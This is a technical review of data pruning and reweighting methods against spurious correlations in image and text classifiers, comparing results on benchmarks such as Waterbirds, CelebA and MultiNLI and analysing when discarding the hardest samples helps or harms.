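The blind cut therefore works best when carriers are hardest to detect. With a shift of 0.2, it misses 14 of the 50 hardest carriers, but this may not matter much, since a network can also fit a few hard samples by memorising them. In the earlier calculation where the cue's squared size was one hundredth of the noise, 50 hard carriers got a third of their extra score from the cue, while 14 would get an eighth.

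In the eyeglasses data, discarding a small share of the hardest photographs raised accuracy on women with glasses. In Hard ImageNet, doing the same lowered the share of dog sleds that the network labelled as skis. Mulchandani and Kim present both results in charts and give no exact figures in the text.

The Hard ImageNet result depends on very few images, because a 10% cut would remove about 10 of the 100 ski images and 6 of the 59 dog sled images. The misclassification rate would also fall if the network began to confuse dog sleds with some other class.

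Fazla and Hashemi build on the finding about hard carriers but do not repeat either experiment. As of October 2026, nobody else appears to have published a replication of the blind cut on a weak cue.

### Why the cut backfires when the cue is strong

When the cue is strong, even the hard samples that carry it look easy, as the last row of the table shows, so the cut misses them. In most benchmarks the cut also does harm, because it removes the hardest samples, and those are the ones that contradict the cue.

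Waterbirds has 1,113 images of waterbirds, 56 of them on land. If the first model has learned only the background, those 56 are the hardest images in the class, and discarding the hardest 5% would remove them all, leaving only waterbirds on water. In the loss formula that Qiu and colleagues used, the best contribution of a cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time is 2.9 before the model learns the core feature. With no conflicting samples left, the best contribution has no upper limit.

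Mulchandani and Kim give this as their reason not to use the blind cut on such data. Dharmasiri and colleagues provide evidence that they are right. They compared several ways of selecting coresets, which are small subsets of a larger training set, by training classifiers on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy for coresets with 40% of the data. The easiest and hardest samples are those with the lowest and highest scores on EL2N, the difficulty measure that Mulchandani and Kim also use. The last column uses group labels to choose equal numbers from each group as far as possible.

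| Dataset | Random 40% | Easiest 40% | Hardest 40% | Random 40%, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| UrbanCars, background cue | 44.8% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
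| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

Keeping the easiest 40% of samples, and so discarding the hardest 60%, did worse than random selection on nine of the ten datasets tested, including all those in the table except CelebA. Mulchandani and Kim recommend a much smaller cut, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size.

The exception may arise because Dharmasiri and colleagues drew equally from each class as far as the dataset allowed. In Waterbirds, that would keep 959 of the 1,113 waterbirds and discard the 154 hardest, which could include all 56 on land. But only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, too few to fill half of a 40% coreset. Every blond portrait would therefore stay, including those of the rare blond men on whom models usually do worst, and only portraits of people with other hair colours would be cut.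 Removing the hardest of those, perhaps people with light brown hair, could make a model more likely to predict "blond".

### Less bias does not always mean more robustness

Based on their results, Dharmasiri and colleagues give practical advice that is nearly the opposite of Mulchandani and Kim's. When nobody has labelled the cue, they suggest keeping the most difficult samples, provided that the coreset is large enough. Both recommendations can be right, because the difficult samples in Dharmasiri and colleagues' benchmarks are disproportionately the ones that counteract the cue, while no sample in the eyeglasses data counteracts it.

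Their results also show that reducing the correlation in the data is not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. They measure the correlation by a bias level, the largest value of $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$ over all classes $y$ and cue values $a$. A value of 1 means that no cue value is more common in any class than in the whole dataset. Selecting the hardest samples lowered the bias level on all five datasets they examined most closely. But on one of them, CivilComments, worst-group accuracy at 40% fell from 77.4% to 63.0%.

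The effect was stronger in small coresets. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the hardest 10% of samples from UrbanCars, with an accompanying object as the cue, the bias level was 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a random selection. But accuracy often collapsed at such sizes.

To separate bias from difficulty, they built coresets with the same number of samples from each group, which kept the bias level fixed, and varied only how they chose samples within each group. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing the hardest samples gave worst-group accuracy that was comparable to random selection or worse. Difficulty therefore affects worst-group accuracy even when the groups are balanced.

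Dharmasiri and colleagues ran a test similar to Mulchandani and Kim's cut. They set aside the hardest 3% of the samples and then chose the hardest of the rest. This raised the bias level but improved worst-group accuracy where keeping the very hardest samples had worked especially badly, for instance in coresets with 2% and 5% of Waterbirds. So the hardest few samples can do harm in strongly biased data too. The test doesn't show whether they do so by teaching the cue or because many of them are mislabeled.

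### The version that uses group labels

For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim instead use group labels to discard the hardest samples from the bias-aligned groups only, so in Waterbirds they keep all images of birds on unusual backgrounds. They also continue discarding until the two classes have equal numbers of images.

The table gives their comparison, listing worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's internal features and fits a new final layer to data with balanced groups.

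| Method | Group labels for the training data | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.81 / 98.10 | 65.9 / 82.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 / 93.3 | 72.6 / 78.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.2 / 97.0 | 71.5 / 82.5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.0 / 93.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Pruning within groups | Yes | 90.93 / 92.48 | 75.88 / 81.07 |

Pruning's results are not directly comparable with those of Just Train Twice, which has to infer the groups that pruning receives as labels. Among the methods that receive group labels, pruning beats last-layer retraining by 0.7 points on Waterbirds, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On MultiNLI, Group DRO scores 1.8 points higher than pruning, although Mulchandani and Kim call their pruning results state of the art.

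The group labels may account for most of the gain on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi reached 92.67% by training on a random tenth of the dataset with the groups balanced, without considering difficulty. Their training set-up differs, so the comparison is not direct, but it suggests that choosing the hardest samples adds little once the groups are known.

After the elimination, average accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 points on MultiNLI. Many users would consider the Waterbirds drop significant, although NC State (2025) stated in a press release about the work that the elimination solves the problem "without causing significant adverse effects".

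### Choosing between the two procedures

In the slides for their talk, Mulchandani and Kim reduce the method to two rules: if the carriers are unidentifiable, prune the hardest samples, and if they are identifiable, prune the hardest samples that contain the cue. But nobody can check whether the carriers are evenly spread by difficulty without knowing which samples they are. A user who guesses wrong and prunes the hardest samples overall when the cue is strong may get a worse model than ordinary training would have given.

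Looking at the samples before discarding them would sometimes help. Up to 36% of the 154 hardest waterbirds would be on land, compared with 5% of the whole class, and a person looking through them would probably notice. In the eyeglasses data, 7% to 10% of the discarded men would wear glasses, about the same share as among all men. A visible difference between the discarded and the remaining samples is therefore a warning against the blind cut. Seeing no difference is weaker evidence that the cut is safe, since people may overlook a cue such as image noise.

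A dataset can also contain strong and weak cues at once. In the eyeglasses data, women probably have long hair more often than men. Long-haired men and short-haired women would then be among the hardest samples, and discarding them would strengthen the model's reliance on hair while weakening its reliance on glasses. Mulchandani and Kim measured only the reliance on glasses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also examines only one cue at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active together.

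I think this is the most serious objection to the blind cut, because ordinary datasets probably contain several cues of different strengths. An easy way to test the objection would be to repeat the eyeglasses experiment and measure accuracy on short-haired women.

### What else the cut removes

The hardest samples in a dataset include mislabelled ones, and removing those helps for reasons unrelated to any spurious cue. *Data Pruning* (2026) compared EL2N with an ideal ranking that removes every mislabelled sample before any correctly labelled one. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with added label errors, the two rankings produced similarly accurate models. Part of the improvement on women with glasses could therefore come from removing mislabelled faces. The user would still benefit, but there would be less support for the explanation that pruning works by removing hard samples that carry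 the cue.

Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and Alonso (2026), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, pruned training texts for sexism detection by EL2N and by a score for how much a text helps a model predict its label. The dataset included counterfactual examples designed to avoid spurious correlations, and pruning improved performance significantly. When class sizes were unequal, they found shortcuts mainly in easy-to-classify sexist texts and hard-to-classify non-sexist texts, and removing these texts helped.

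A word that is common in sexist texts would be expected to produce that pattern, because it makes those texts easy to classify and misleads the model on harmless texts that also contain it. Removing only those harmless texts would strengthen the shortcut, so the choice of which samples to prune depends on their class as well as their difficulty. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call pruning hard texts promising in general "when shortcuts are not present". Their work supports the method as a way to clean data, but it did not test the method on a weak cue, and checking their condition again requires knowing what the data contain.

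Hard samples can also be correct and valuable. If 50 of the 5,000 men have an unusual appearance and 30 of them fall in the hardest tenth, removing that tenth leaves only 20 to learn from, yet average accuracy would hardly change. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. Taking an equal share from every class protects whole classes, but not rare groups within them.

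The size of the cut matters for the same reason. In *Data Pruning*, random selection beat every scoring method when only a very small part of the data remained, which suggests that a training set that small needs both easy and hard samples. Mulchandani and Kim say that they tuned no settings, but someone still has to choose how much to discard and when to measure difficulty. They measured it after one, five or ten epochs, depending on the dataset. They report that a wide range of cuts worked on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where they had group labels. Ordinary validation data can show when a blind cut has removed too much, but without women with glasses they can't show whether it has removed enough.

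### Two difficulty scores instead of one

Fazla and Hashemi select samples by two separate scores because a single difficulty score mixes the cue with the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of each dataset and, for comparison, on all of it.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars, background cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
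| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest 10% by EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random 10%, balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% selected by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The two-score selection needs no group labels, yet it roughly matched or beat a random selection with balanced groups on all four datasets. It could plausibly replace Mulchandani and Kim's group-labelled procedure when the cue is strong, especially since larger selections leave out the samples with strong cues and the hardest core features.

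The objection matters less for weak cues. If glasses barely affect a photograph's difficulty, a single score mostly measures the core feature, which is what the blind cut needs. Fazla and Hashemi built their method for strong correlations and tested it only on those. In the coloured digits, the cue matches the label for 99.5% of the training samples. With a weak cue, their first model would probably learn the core feature instead of the cue.

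### Selecting data by its effect on a few labelled examples

Another way to avoid labelling the training data is to use a small validation set with group labels. One can estimate how training on each sample changes the validation loss and give harmful samples less weight. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) describes MAPLE, a method that reweights training samples using a validation set with annotated cues.

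The earlier two-feature model shows why this might work for glasses. A training step of size $\eta$ on sample $i$ changes the loss on validation sample $v$ by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx -\eta\,(1-p_i)(1-p_v)\,y_i y_v\,(c_i c_v + s_i s_v)$$

Let $v$ be a woman with glasses whose core evidence is $c_v = -1$. For an easy man with glasses and $c_i = 1$, the last bracket is zero, because training on him teaches the model equally about faces and about glasses, and the two effects on her loss cancel. The hard man in the earlier example had a core score of −0.85, compared with 4.6 for the easy man, so his $c_i$ is about −0.18. The bracket is then 1.18, and training on him raises her loss. For an equally hard man without glasses, the bracket is only 0.18.

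Difficulty alone can't distinguish these two men, but their effects on the validation loss differ by a factor of more than six. The method could therefore remove the harmful carriers and keep most of the other hard samples. But it needs photographs of women with glasses, so someone must already suspect the cue or have seen the model fail. The estimates would also be much noisier in a deep network than in this model. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on a cue as rare as the glasses.

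### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious cue has often also learned the core feature, but its last layer gives the cue too much weight. Fitting a new last layer to a small set with balanced groups can correct this. In Zhao and Zhang's comparison, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

This approach should suit a rare cue in one respect, since the balanced set can be small even if the training set is large. The balanced set would again have to include women with glasses, and the network's features would have to represent faces well enough to classify them without relying on the glasses. The results were obtained with strong cues.

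Some versions try to avoid group labels. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) divides each class in a held-out set into samples the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, then takes the same number from each part. It chooses that number by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so it still needs group labels for tuning. In data like the eyeglasses set, taking equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified samples would not balance samples with glasses against those without.

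*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) tries to balance the four CelebA groups with weights that depend only on a first model's predictions and the class label. A small network trained to find such weights failed even with access to the true groups. Any such weighting must give the same weight to two people with the same label and the same prediction, even if they belong to different groups. This is usually the case for a weak cue, because the predictions for men with and without glasses overlap almost completely.

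### Balancing the distributions of the classes

Class-conditional distribution balancing weights the samples so that the cue has the same distribution in every class and no longer helps predict the label. The original version, from 2025, takes internal features from a biased model, summarises each class's features with a single bell-shaped distribution, and adjusts the weights until these distributions match. It does not sort samples into groups.

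Zhao and Zhang's refinement does sort them. They train a model on a random 10% of the data, select the half of each class on which it is most confident, train a new model on that half, and repeat. The final model's predicted class serves as the label for the cue. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$ that this model assigns to class $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of the whole dataset that it assigns to class $i$, the balancing weight is

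$$W_{ij} = \frac{q_i}{P_{ij}}$$

In the idealised Waterbirds, a model that classifies by background alone gets 95% of each class right. The weights are then 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for aligned samples and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for conflicting ones, and they remove the correlation exactly.

But Zhao and Zhang divide each weight by the number of samples with the same class and prediction, then draw training samples according to the result. This gives the conflicting samples 19 times the total weight of the aligned ones, so the background points to the wrong class in 95% of the samples drawn. They describe their weighting as more aggressive than ordinary group balancing and argue that this helps. Their worst-group accuracy was 90.56% on Waterbirds and 89.22% on CelebA, compared with 72.60% and 47.20% for ordinary training.

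The same formula could do great damage when the cue is weak. Suppose the final model classifies faces by their core features and gets 2% of the men and 2% of the women wrong. The 200 misclassified people would receive 98% of the total weight, and most of them would be hard to classify or mislabelled. This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result. Zhao and Zhang choose the final model by its worst-class accuracy on the validation data, which might reveal the damage but would not repair it.

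The original version would have a related problem. If the biased model's features represent the face instead of the glasses, making the features of men and women match means giving more weight to faces that could belong to either.

Zhao and Zhang tested only common cues and acknowledge that their method may fail when a model's overfitting does not capture the cue. They give CelebA, where only one group is a minority, as an example. The method's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for finding the smallest group was 0.47 on CelebA and 0.64 on Waterbirds.

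*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each sample its own weight, even within a group. On Waterbirds, the average weights of the two conflicting groups were 6.32 and 10.19, compared with 1 under uniform weighting. These groups make up 5% of the images but would receive more than a third of the total weight. The reported weights are for Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, which are standard benchmarks with common cues, so they don't show what the method would do with a cue that only a few samples contain.
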